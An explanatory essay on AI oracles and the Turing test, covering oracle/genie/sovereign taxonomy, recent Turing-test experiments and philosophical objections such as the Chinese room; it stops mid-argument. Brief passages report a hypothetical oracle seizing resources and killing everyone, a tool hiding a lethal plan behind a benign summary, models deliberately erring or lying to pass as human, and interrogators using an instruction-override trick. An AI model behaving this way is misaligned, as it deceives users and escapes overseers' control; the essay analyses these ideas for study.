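# AI oracles and the Turing test: do convincing answers lead to superhuman judgement?

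## What an AI oracle is and what the Turing test asks

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world, leaving people to decide what to do with its answers. The idea came from worry about what very capable machines might do. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a workable substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a human interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through a text conversation. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both involve a machine that produces written answers, and a machine whose answers pass for a person's may seem worth consulting.

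### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the observation that human intelligence may not be a ceiling for machines. A system far above it would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected, so the paper examines a restricted case, an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. Even that case raised considerable difficulties. *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reports the 2012 paper's conclusion that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act.

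Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with three other types of AI. Katja Grace (2014) defines them in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly to achieve long-range objectives. A tool, unlike both, does not pursue goals. The entry on tool AI at the EA Forum, another discussion site, contrasts it with an agent and notes the claim that it is less risky.

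Suppose a town wants shorter queues at its main junction. An oracle would return a new timing plan for the traffic lights, and the town's engineers would decide whether to adopt it. A genie would reprogram the lights on command and then stop. A sovereign would have the standing aim of keeping traffic moving, and without further instruction it would keep retiming lights and might close a road. A tool would be something like the simulation program the engineers already run, for which they choose each input themselves.

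Grace suggests that two quantities underlie these types: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. On this view, even an AI that did an ordinary office job on its own initiative would count as a "sovereign". Oracles fit the scheme awkwardly, because some would be tools and others would be goal-directed systems under tight constraint. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes them as a subtype of genie. The definition of an oracle doesn't settle which type it is, because it restricts only what the system does and not how it works inside.

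Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that an oracle's internal workings still matter. Very few of the possible answers to a hard question are right, so a system that reliably finds them must have some process for selecting them, which he counted as pursuing a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so a sufficiently capable oracle might try to seize resources to answer better. Pedrochaves and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an oracle turns all matter outside its box into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process.

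The first half of this argument seems right, but the second half needs an extra premise, that the system itself plans how to become more accurate. A calculator also hits a narrow target, but it doesn't try to acquire more circuits. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that plans how to acquire knowledge and rewrites its own code, and the argument is strong when applied to such a system. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy, which pedrochaves and colleagues summarise, accordingly separates oracles with goals from systems that only compute an output from an input. The second group includes advisors, which work out what people ought to do, question-answerers, and predictors, which take a body of data and return probabilities for future data.

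None of these types requires a particular level of ability. Bostrom mostly uses "oracle" for a system that surpasses people on every subject, but Grace's summary also counts the pocket calculator as an existing narrow oracle. Oracles can also differ in the form of their answers. A yes-or-no oracle needs one bit to give its best guess and a few more to give its confidence. An oracle that takes open questions needs a way to rank true answers by usefulness, because "prices will change" is a true but unhelpful answer to many questions about the economy.

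### When a chatbot is an oracle

A chatbot acts as an oracle as long as it only produces text for a person to read. For example, someone asks whether two medicines interact, reads the reply and decides whether to call a pharmacist. The chatbot stops being an oracle once a developer connects it to software that acts on its output, such as a program that sends emails, runs code or places orders. It then works as a genie while it carries out a command. If it has a standing task and no one checks each step, it becomes a sovereign in Grace's modest sense.

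The word "oracle" describes how a model is used more than the model itself, since the same model can answer a question and later book a flight. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies is mostly reading, though each search is also a small action on someone else's computer. A user who pastes every answer into a command line unread is in practice using the oracle as a genie, as is someone who runs a short script that queries an oracle every minute for the next action and carries it out. Grace reports Bostrom's point that each of his types could more or less imitate the others, which is why he treats them as different approaches to control and not as different levels of power. The oracle arrangement puts a person between the answer and the action, and how much protection this gives depends mostly on how carefully that person checks the answer.

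### Turing's other oracle

Turing used the word "oracle" for something quite different in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), eleven years before he described his test. The paper deals with a class of mathematical statements that he called number-theoretic. Each states that some function, computable by a simple rule, equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, can take this form. Turing supposed that mathematicians had some unspecified means of settling every such statement, "a kind of oracle as it were". The only thing he said about its nature was that it cannot be a machine.

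Turing then attached this oracle to a computing machine and called the result an o-machine. The machine follows its table of instructions until it enters a special internal state, *o*. The oracle then determines whether the statement the machine has marked on its tape is true, and the machine moves into one state if it is and another if it isn't.

The purpose was to show that even such a device has limits. Take the question whether a given o-machine will go on printing 0s and 1s for ever, and suppose that some o-machine could answer it for every o-machine. It would then be possible to list all the machines that print for ever. Write $\phi_n(m)$ for the $m$-th digit that the $n$-th machine on the list prints. Now build an o-machine whose $n$-th digit is $1-\phi_n(n)$, the opposite of the $n$-th digit of the $n$-th machine. It too prints for ever, so it has a place on the list, say place $K$.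 Its own $K$-th digit must then satisfy

$$\phi_K(K) = 1 - \phi_K(K),$$

which neither 0 nor 1 does. No o-machine can therefore answer the question.

In computer science, "oracle" still has roughly this meaning, a black box that solves any instance of a given problem in one step. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry objects to Bostrom's use of the word for that reason. The objection is fair as a point about vocabulary, and there is also a difference of substance, because a mathematical oracle is right by definition and nobody has to decide whether to believe it. An AI oracle is a machine, which Turing said his oracle could not be, and people have to find out how accurate it is.

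### The game and the question it replaced

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. Answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

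Turing deliberately had the test conducted in writing. This separates intellectual from physical capacities, so a machine isn't penalized for lacking skin or a voice, and it lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. An oracle similarly takes questions and answers them in text. But the interrogator is judging whether a human or a machine is answering, while someone who consults an oracle wants to know whether the answer is true.

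Turing expected machines to surpass people. In the 1950 paper he allowed that some people might be cleverer than any given machine, but added that other machines might be cleverer still. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) questioned the common view that you cannot make a machine to think for you. He thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. This was conjecture, and Turing's game could not have tested it, because a machine that plainly outdid every human would be recognisable as a machine.

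### How a language model comes by its answers

Most systems that people now consult as oracles are language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers usually train them in three stages, though in practice they mix and repeat these stages.

Developers first train the model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it gave probability $p$ to the one that came next, its penalty is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty over an enormous quantity of text. This rewards truth to the extent that the text is true. To do well on "The capital of Australia is", the model must favour "Canberra", but if enough people had written "Sydney", it would do better to favour that.

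A model that only continues text is an awkward thing to consult, because it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on human approval. Raters, people who judge answers for quality, compare pairs of answers and say which is better. From these comparisons developers commonly build a second model that gives each answer a score $s$, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

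$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Accuracy raises the score only where raters notice it and care about it.

Some tasks allow a stricter test because answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and computer programs that must pass a set of tests. Developers let the model make many attempts at these tasks, check each one, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Sounding persuasive doesn't help the model unless the checker is faulty. But no automatic check exists for whether a company should settle a lawsuit, or whether a patient with vague symptoms can safely wait a month.

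### Convincing, correct and deferred to

These forms of training reward different things in an answer, and discussions of oracles go wrong when they confuse them. An answer is convincing if its reader accepts it as a human's in the Turing test, or as true in ordinary use. An answer is correct if it is true or if events bear it out. People defer to an answer when they rely on it instead of their own reasoning.

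Turing's own paper includes an example of a convincing answer that is wrong. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the error. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine because its arithmetic was too accurate. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator, so a wrong answer can help it win.

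Something similar can happen when people judge the content and do not care who wrote it. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on whether tools really avoid the dangers of agents, imagines a tool that ranks plans by whether people would agree to a summary of them. The top-ranked plan might be to kill all humans, with the summary "cure all humans". This extreme example assumes a search powerful enough to find such plans, but the mechanism is ordinary. When answers are ranked by how people react to them, a wrong answer can rank as high as a right one if it produces the same reaction.

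How much people defer to a source does not always match how human it seems or how accurate it is. People rely on a pocket calculator, which could not pass for a person, because it has a long record of being right. They also rely on confident advisers who have no such record, and ignore accurate warnings that come in an unwelcome form. Deference describes how people behave, and whether they have good reason for it depends on how accurate the source is compared with their own reasoning or with whoever else they might have asked.

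Accuracy alone is not judgement. The calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but a fixed procedure settles arithmetic. Judgement means reaching a sound conclusion where no such procedure exists, as in a forecast, a diagnosis or a legal verdict. It is superhuman when it is reliably more accurate than that of the best human experts on the same questions. Whether machines can reach it by giving convincing answers, and whether such answers give anyone good reason to defer, depends largely on who is judging. The easiest way to convince an expert who can check every claim may well be to be right, but a reader who can check nothing will find a fluent mistake just as convincing as a correct answer. On questions where a machine's judgement is superhuman, even the best experts would by definition be wrong more often than the machine.

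## How a Turing test reaches its verdict, and what the verdict measures

Turing left most practical details of his game open, so anyone who runs it has to choose how long people talk, who takes part and what counts as success. These choices can change the result completely. In the version that most researchers regard as standard, an interrogator questions two hidden witnesses, one a person and the other a machine.

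### From the first message to the verdict

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games of this kind, each at most five minutes long. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research.

In each game, software paired two participants, made one the interrogator and the other a witness, and added a machine as the second witness. The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app and wrote first to each witness. Messages could be up to 300 characters, nobody could send two in a row, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were the human. When time ran out, or sooner if they felt ready, the interrogator chose one witness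 as the human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Each participant played eight rounds, four in each role.

The software also delayed the machine's replies by a time that depended on the length of the messages, so that speed alone would not give it away. Turing's imagined machine likewise took time over the sum it got wrong, answering 105621 instead of 105721. This is a realistic mistake, which someone adding on paper would make by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column. In the hundreds column, 9 and 7 would then make 16, without the carried 1 that raises it to 17.

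A machine's win rate is the share of such games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, for example, won 185 of 254 games (73%) when instructed to play a certain character. Interrogators have to choose one witness or the other, so they correctly identified the human in the remaining 27%.

### Reading a win rate of 50%

If nothing in the two conversations separated the machine from the person, an interrogator could only guess, and the win rate would settle near 50%. But a win rate near 50% doesn't mean the machine was indistinguishable from the person, because bored interrogators who clicked at random would produce the same result, however poor the machine was.

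Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that works by simple rules. Interrogators who are trying, and who have a workable interface, ought to catch it. They mostly did, and ELIZA won only 23% of its games. A crude model helps to interpret that figure. Suppose that a share $q$ of interrogators recognise the machine and the rest guess. The win rate is then

$$W = \frac{1-q}{2},$$

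and a win rate of 23% gives $q = 0.54$. On this model, a little over half the interrogators recognised ELIZA. The model also has a ceiling, because $W$ can never exceed 50%. A machine that reliably wins more often than that must be misleading people, since mere confusion or laziness would not be enough.

The model is too simple in one respect, because many interrogators who picked ELIZA as the human had a reason, such as "I don't think AI would be so rude". They compared ELIZA with what they expected of a modern chatbot, and a bad program from the 1960s did not match.

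Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve with fewer games. Among the Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without a character to play won 32 of 76 games (42%) and still passed, because 76 games are too few to distinguish 42% from 50% with confidence. It clearly failed among the undergraduates. Playing fewer games doesn't make it easier to achieve a win rate significantly above 50%.

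Others have used a much lower bar. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* how the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. The organisers relied on Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Used as a pass mark, this prediction would require a win rate of only 30%, but Turing offered it as a forecast of progress.

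### The character that made the difference

Jones and Bergen's main results appear below. Llama-3.1 is a language model from Meta, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model than GPT-4.5.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
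| Llama-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The persona was a set of instructions to answer as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions with seven models. Without the persona, the models were still told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received useful background, such as recent news and how much the participants were earning, but this wasn't enough. Interviewed for *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but are less able to work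 out what that takes.

One may doubt whether a model has passed if it had to be told how. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, follows somebody's instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This seems right, but the win rate then measures the model and its instructions together, and the researchers supplied part of the skill.

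The bottom two rows of the table matter most for oracles. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o could give useful answers on an enormous range of subjects and ELIZA had no knowledge of any of them. The win rate did not show which system was worth consulting.

The median conversation in the five-minute games contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, but interrogators still could not reliably identify either language model. GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only marginally above chance. It is hard to say why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, because both the model and the length of the game had changed. Llama-3.1 played at both lengths,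 and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. The longer games may have helped interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be luck.

### What interrogators asked and what gave machines away

Turing's sample questions included arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19% of games, they asked the witness outright whether it was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

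The most successful interrogators were those who wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. That makes sense, because language models learn from text full of people describing experiences such as being in love.

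The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were mostly about the witness's manner. They most often cited style, such as a typo, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or a witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator chose a witness as the human because the witness lacked a fact "that any AI should know".

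People who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no better at identifying the human. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were also more accurate with almost every kind of question, perhaps because they could tell whether a witness knew the campus and its slang. Even so, when GPT-4.5 was given a persona, they picked it as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

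Jones and Bergen explain how a machine could be more convincing as a human than actual humans. Interrogators cannot directly observe whether a witness is human, so they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. A well-chosen character can fit their idea of a person better than a real person who happens to be stiff or distracted. The human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

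A win rate of 73% also means that reversing every interrogator's verdict would identify the machine 73% of the time, so the machine and the humans were not strictly indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen answer that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed, and that a machine need only beat most of them. That is a fair reply, but it means the contest is about seeming human to a particular audience, and the result can change as that audience learns what machines sound like.

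### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues object that earlier experiments departed from Turing's design, above all by setting a time limit, which Turing's rules did not include. They ran the game in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the human witness in another, and let each interrogator take as long as they liked. Nobody played twice, and students of computer science and philosophy could not take part in the games with a machine. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o.

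They also ran Turing's original party game between a man and a woman, because his question implies that a machine passes if interrogators err at least as often with it as they do in that game. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. With GPT-4-Turbo, interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, so it failed badly by Turing's standard.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines passed. Their own interrogators did take longer, averaging about 14 minutes with the machine and 24 minutes with the man and woman. But the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the verdict was right. This is weak evidence either way, because only one verdict about the machine was wrong. Stronger evidence against their suggestion is that GPT-5 and Llama-3.1 both still did well in Jones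 and Bergen's fifteen-minute games.

The instructions are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student, use formal language, make frequent grammatical errors and keep to two sentences. This is an odd way for a student to chat, and unlike the slang that worked well for GPT-4.5. They also told the model to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't delay its reply by choosing different words, so unless other software added the pause, its speed would have been a clue that it was a machine.

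The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also caught GPT-4o in almost four games out of five when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but a test of one old model with one set of instructions can't support that. Their benchmark may be more useful than their verdict on machines. Interrogators were right about GPT-5 in 41% of the fifteen-minute games, close to the 43% in the New Zealand game between men and women. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but on Turing's criterion GPT-5 appears to have done about as well as a man imitating a woman. An untimed game with GPT-5 and the slang-using persona would settle more than either study does.

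### Reading a transcript and asking your own questions

Many tests called Turing tests drop the comparison between two witnesses. The largest was "Human or Not?", an online game that about 1.5 million people played. As Temtsin and colleagues describe it, each player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether the partner was a person or a chatbot, and players who had chatted with a chatbot guessed correctly 60% of the time. Some human players pretended to be chatbots to fool their partners, which makes the figure harder to interpret. A game with one witness is also easier for the machine, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with and a trusting interrogator can call everybody human.

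*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is a much broader study that shows the role of the questioner more clearly. It compared how well people recognise machine answers in six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. The answers came from 636 people and 37 AI models, most of them now old. In 72,191 trials, human and AI judges had to say whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026).

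People who read finished conversations recognised human contributions 66% of the time and machine contributions 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues average the two into a single score, here about 0.57, where 0.5 means judges can't tell humans from machines and 1 means they always can. GPT-4o scored between 0.44 and 0.56 across the six tasks, close to chance. But in Jones and Bergen's live games, where interrogators could question it alongside a real person, GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of the time.

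Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they let judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The judges were right every time, but Antipov reports that there were only ten of these conversations, too few to show that judges are nearly infallible. A judge who was right 74% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty. GPT-3.5 was also recognisable for reasons that had little to do with its answers. It refused some questions on the ground that it was an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. In a follow-up of 188 trials using a Llama model with its safeguards off, the judges made some mistakes, although they did better as the conversation went on.

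Choosing the questions appears to help judges a good deal, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the live tests changed several things at once. The judges who read transcripts saw conversations on set topics, such as films and sports, in which nobody was trying to find out whether a speaker was a machine.

A judge can also miss a difference that exists. Zhang and colleagues trained simple programs to sort human answers from machine ones, and these beat human judges in most of the tasks. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that the gap was widest for word associations, where a program caught 91% of the machine-made ones and people caught 47%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the program had learned from labelled examples and most of the people had seen none, but it shows that the answers contained clues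 that people missed.

The study also bears on whether passing for human goes with being right. Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people had almost no correlation with standard measures of performance, though this finding rests only on the captioning task, where they had clear accuracy scores to compare. One captioning model, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on the usual measures, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for a person's. Those measures compare a caption with captions that people wrote, so they are a fairly loose guide to truth. This also makes it more surprising that higher scores did so little to make a caption pass as human.

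In their hypothetical example, a dog in a photograph is mostly hidden, and people mistake it for a wolf. A machine that also says "wolf" imitates people well but is wrong, while one that correctly says "dog" may reveal that it is a machine.

### What the game rewards in an oracle

The same thing happens with questions of fact. Suppose an interrogator asks one question that a share $h$ of people can answer, while the machine answers it correctly with probability $m$. Suppose also that the interrogator knows both numbers and looks only at whether each answer is right. If exactly one witness is right, the best guess follows from which of $m$ and $h$ is larger, and if both are right or both are wrong, the interrogator has to toss a coin. The machine's win rate works out as

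$$W = \frac{1-|m-h|}{2}.$$

If 2% of people could answer a question about a rare drug interaction, a machine that always gets it right wins 1% of games, while a machine that gets it right 2% of the time, as people do, wins 50%. The formula penalises a machine equally for knowing more than people and for knowing less.

Real interrogators don't know these numbers and rarely ask such questions, so the penalty in Jones and Bergen's games was probably small, and the persona seems to have succeeded more because of its style. But when interrogators did notice what a witness knew, it shifted their verdicts in the direction the formula predicts. A system tuned to win would learn to deny being a machine and to say it had no idea about the drugs, even though someone consulting an oracle needs the answer. Winning is also a poor reason to trust a system's advice, because for the models the test is "a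 game about lying", as Jones told Dolan.

A pass doesn't show that the machine is ignorant, either. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without its persona, and a user who asked it a question without the persona would have got its usual answer. The win rate is weak evidence of how good that answer would be. Whether passing shows understanding is a separate question.

Jones and Bergen defend the test on different grounds. Most tests of AI use a fixed list of questions, and a model's training data may include the answers. An interrogator can ask anything, follow up on a weak reply and change tactics when one fails. They argue that the game measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That matters to someone trying to prevent fraud, or to an employer whose staff mainly hold short conversations, and a list of questions with known answers would not measure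 it. They add that a machine can't reach 50% through simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. That standard is demanding, but it is still a measure of plausibility.

Using experts in the test would take this defence further. If the human witness and the interrogator were both cardiologists, a machine would need a cardiologist's knowledge to pass, so passing would be real evidence about the quality of its answers. Suppose the cardiologists could answer 90% of the questions. By the formula, a machine that was also right 90% of the time would win half of its one-question games. A machine that was always right would win only 45%, so it would still score lower for being better than the experts.

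## Whether answering well shows understanding

A person who could answer 90% of a cardiologist's questions, whatever they were, would have to understand a lot about hearts. It is natural to reason the same way about a machine, and Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, sets this out as a short argument: a machine that passes a Turing test gives sensible replies to whatever an interrogator types; anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent; therefore, a machine that passes is intelligent.

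The premise that sensible replies are enough for intelligence is doubtful. In people, understanding involves several things that normally occur together. Someone who understands heart valves can answer questions about them, can explain them in a way that holds up when the questions change, and is conscious of having grasped the subject. An examiner who checks one of these can usually assume the others. A machine may have some without the others, and people who disagree about whether machines understand often have different ones in mind.

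### The man in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle began his best-known attack on this premise with a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear it will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) denied that the program understood the stories.

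Suppose that Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He identifies each symbol only by its shape, and the rulebook tells him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. His answers look equally good in both languages, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. When he answers in Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

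One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, doing the calculations in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer that a man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the man must understand whatever any process inside him understands. Using the rules to answer questions about a restaurant story would require keeping track of who ordered what and whether anyone ate it, yet the man would know none of this. Searle's opponents can say that the man's head contains one process that follows the story and another that doesn't. Searle replies that the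 process handling the Chinese has only meaningless symbols to work with, which mostly repeats his original claim. But his opponents' only evidence that this process understands anything is that its answers are good, and Searle is right that the dispute was about whether good answers show understanding.

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answers that the man in the room could operate the robot too. Some of his symbols would come from the camera, but he wouldn't know that, and to him they would be just more squiggles.

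*The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think. His 1980 conclusion was a little narrower, that nothing could understand solely because it ran the right program. He thought that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

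Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to distrust an oracle's answers. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a Chinese speaker who asked whether the man in a story ate his hamburger could rely on the reply.

### A machine made of recorded answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the same premise by describing a machine so simple that hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Unlike Searle, he accepted that a programmed machine might have an intelligence of its own. He claimed only that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its replies.

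Block imagines a large, well-funded team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second person always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might choose the ones his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but that is no evidence that he is good at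 chess.

Some philosophers agree that the machine lacks intelligence but deny that its inner workings are the reason. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the lack to its linguistic behaviour.

The list would also be impossibly long. With 26 letters and a space, each character has 27 possibilities, so the number of strings of 1,000 characters is

$$27^{1000} \approx 10^{1431}.$$

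Most of these are gibberish, which Block tries to exclude from his own estimate. He assumes $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. His figure is still larger because an hour's conversation is much longer than 1,000 characters.

Block replied that the size doesn't matter. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. This seems right, but someone impressed by a machine's answers need not hold that definition. They may treat the answers as evidence, and evidence can be very strong without ruling out every conceivable alternative.

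### How short a conversation rules out the list

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this more practical view in *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), calling the Turing test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He argued that nothing could sustain an unrestricted conversation without being able to do many other intelligent things, so a few good questions test far more than knowledge of their subjects.

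Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, supports this view with a calculation. It starts from a limit on how much any machine could store. Physics suggests that the whole universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits of information, and Shieber raises this to $10^{200}$ to be safe. Each further bit of information in the interrogator's questions doubles the number of conversations that the list has to cover, so the list outgrows the universe after

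$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 664 \text{ bits}.$$

Shieber calculates that no list that could physically exist would cover every English question of about 670 characters, a length that takes less than a minute to say aloud. The calculation assumes that English carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before.

Real machines would run out of stored replies much sooner. A language model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each holds about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If it were only a list of recorded conversations, it would run out after about 44 characters.

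An interrogator sees only a few conversations, so Shieber also has to generalise from those to all the others, which he does by treating them as a random sample. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than three-quarters of $k$ random ones is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof, because repeated questioning can make the chance of a mistake as small as one likes. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other objection might succeed.

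Passing an unrestricted test is therefore good evidence that a machine does something more general than recall, but this assumes that the questions are a random sample of everything anyone could type. Interrogators don't choose their questions that way. In Jones and Bergen's games they mostly made small talk. Block suggested that a fairly small stock of recorded conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Success at small talk is little evidence that a machine would do well on a very different sort of question, such as one put to an oracle about a rare disease.

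*The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, adds that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people try to score well on it. GPT-4.5's higher win rate when given a persona fits that concern. The post's author was also willing to bet that the first machine to pass would be neither conscious nor intelligent, though a bet isn't evidence.

Shieber also points out that such a test convinces only the person who asks the questions. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether the questioner kept to subjects the machine was known to handle well. For the same reason, a published collection of an oracle's impressive answers is weaker evidence than the same number of good answers to one's own questions.

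### The octopus and the bear

Language models are too small to be lists of recorded conversations, but their size doesn't show what they have learned. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is excellent at finding patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but in time it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which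 are all she has. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't connect the words with things, so it can't give useful advice.

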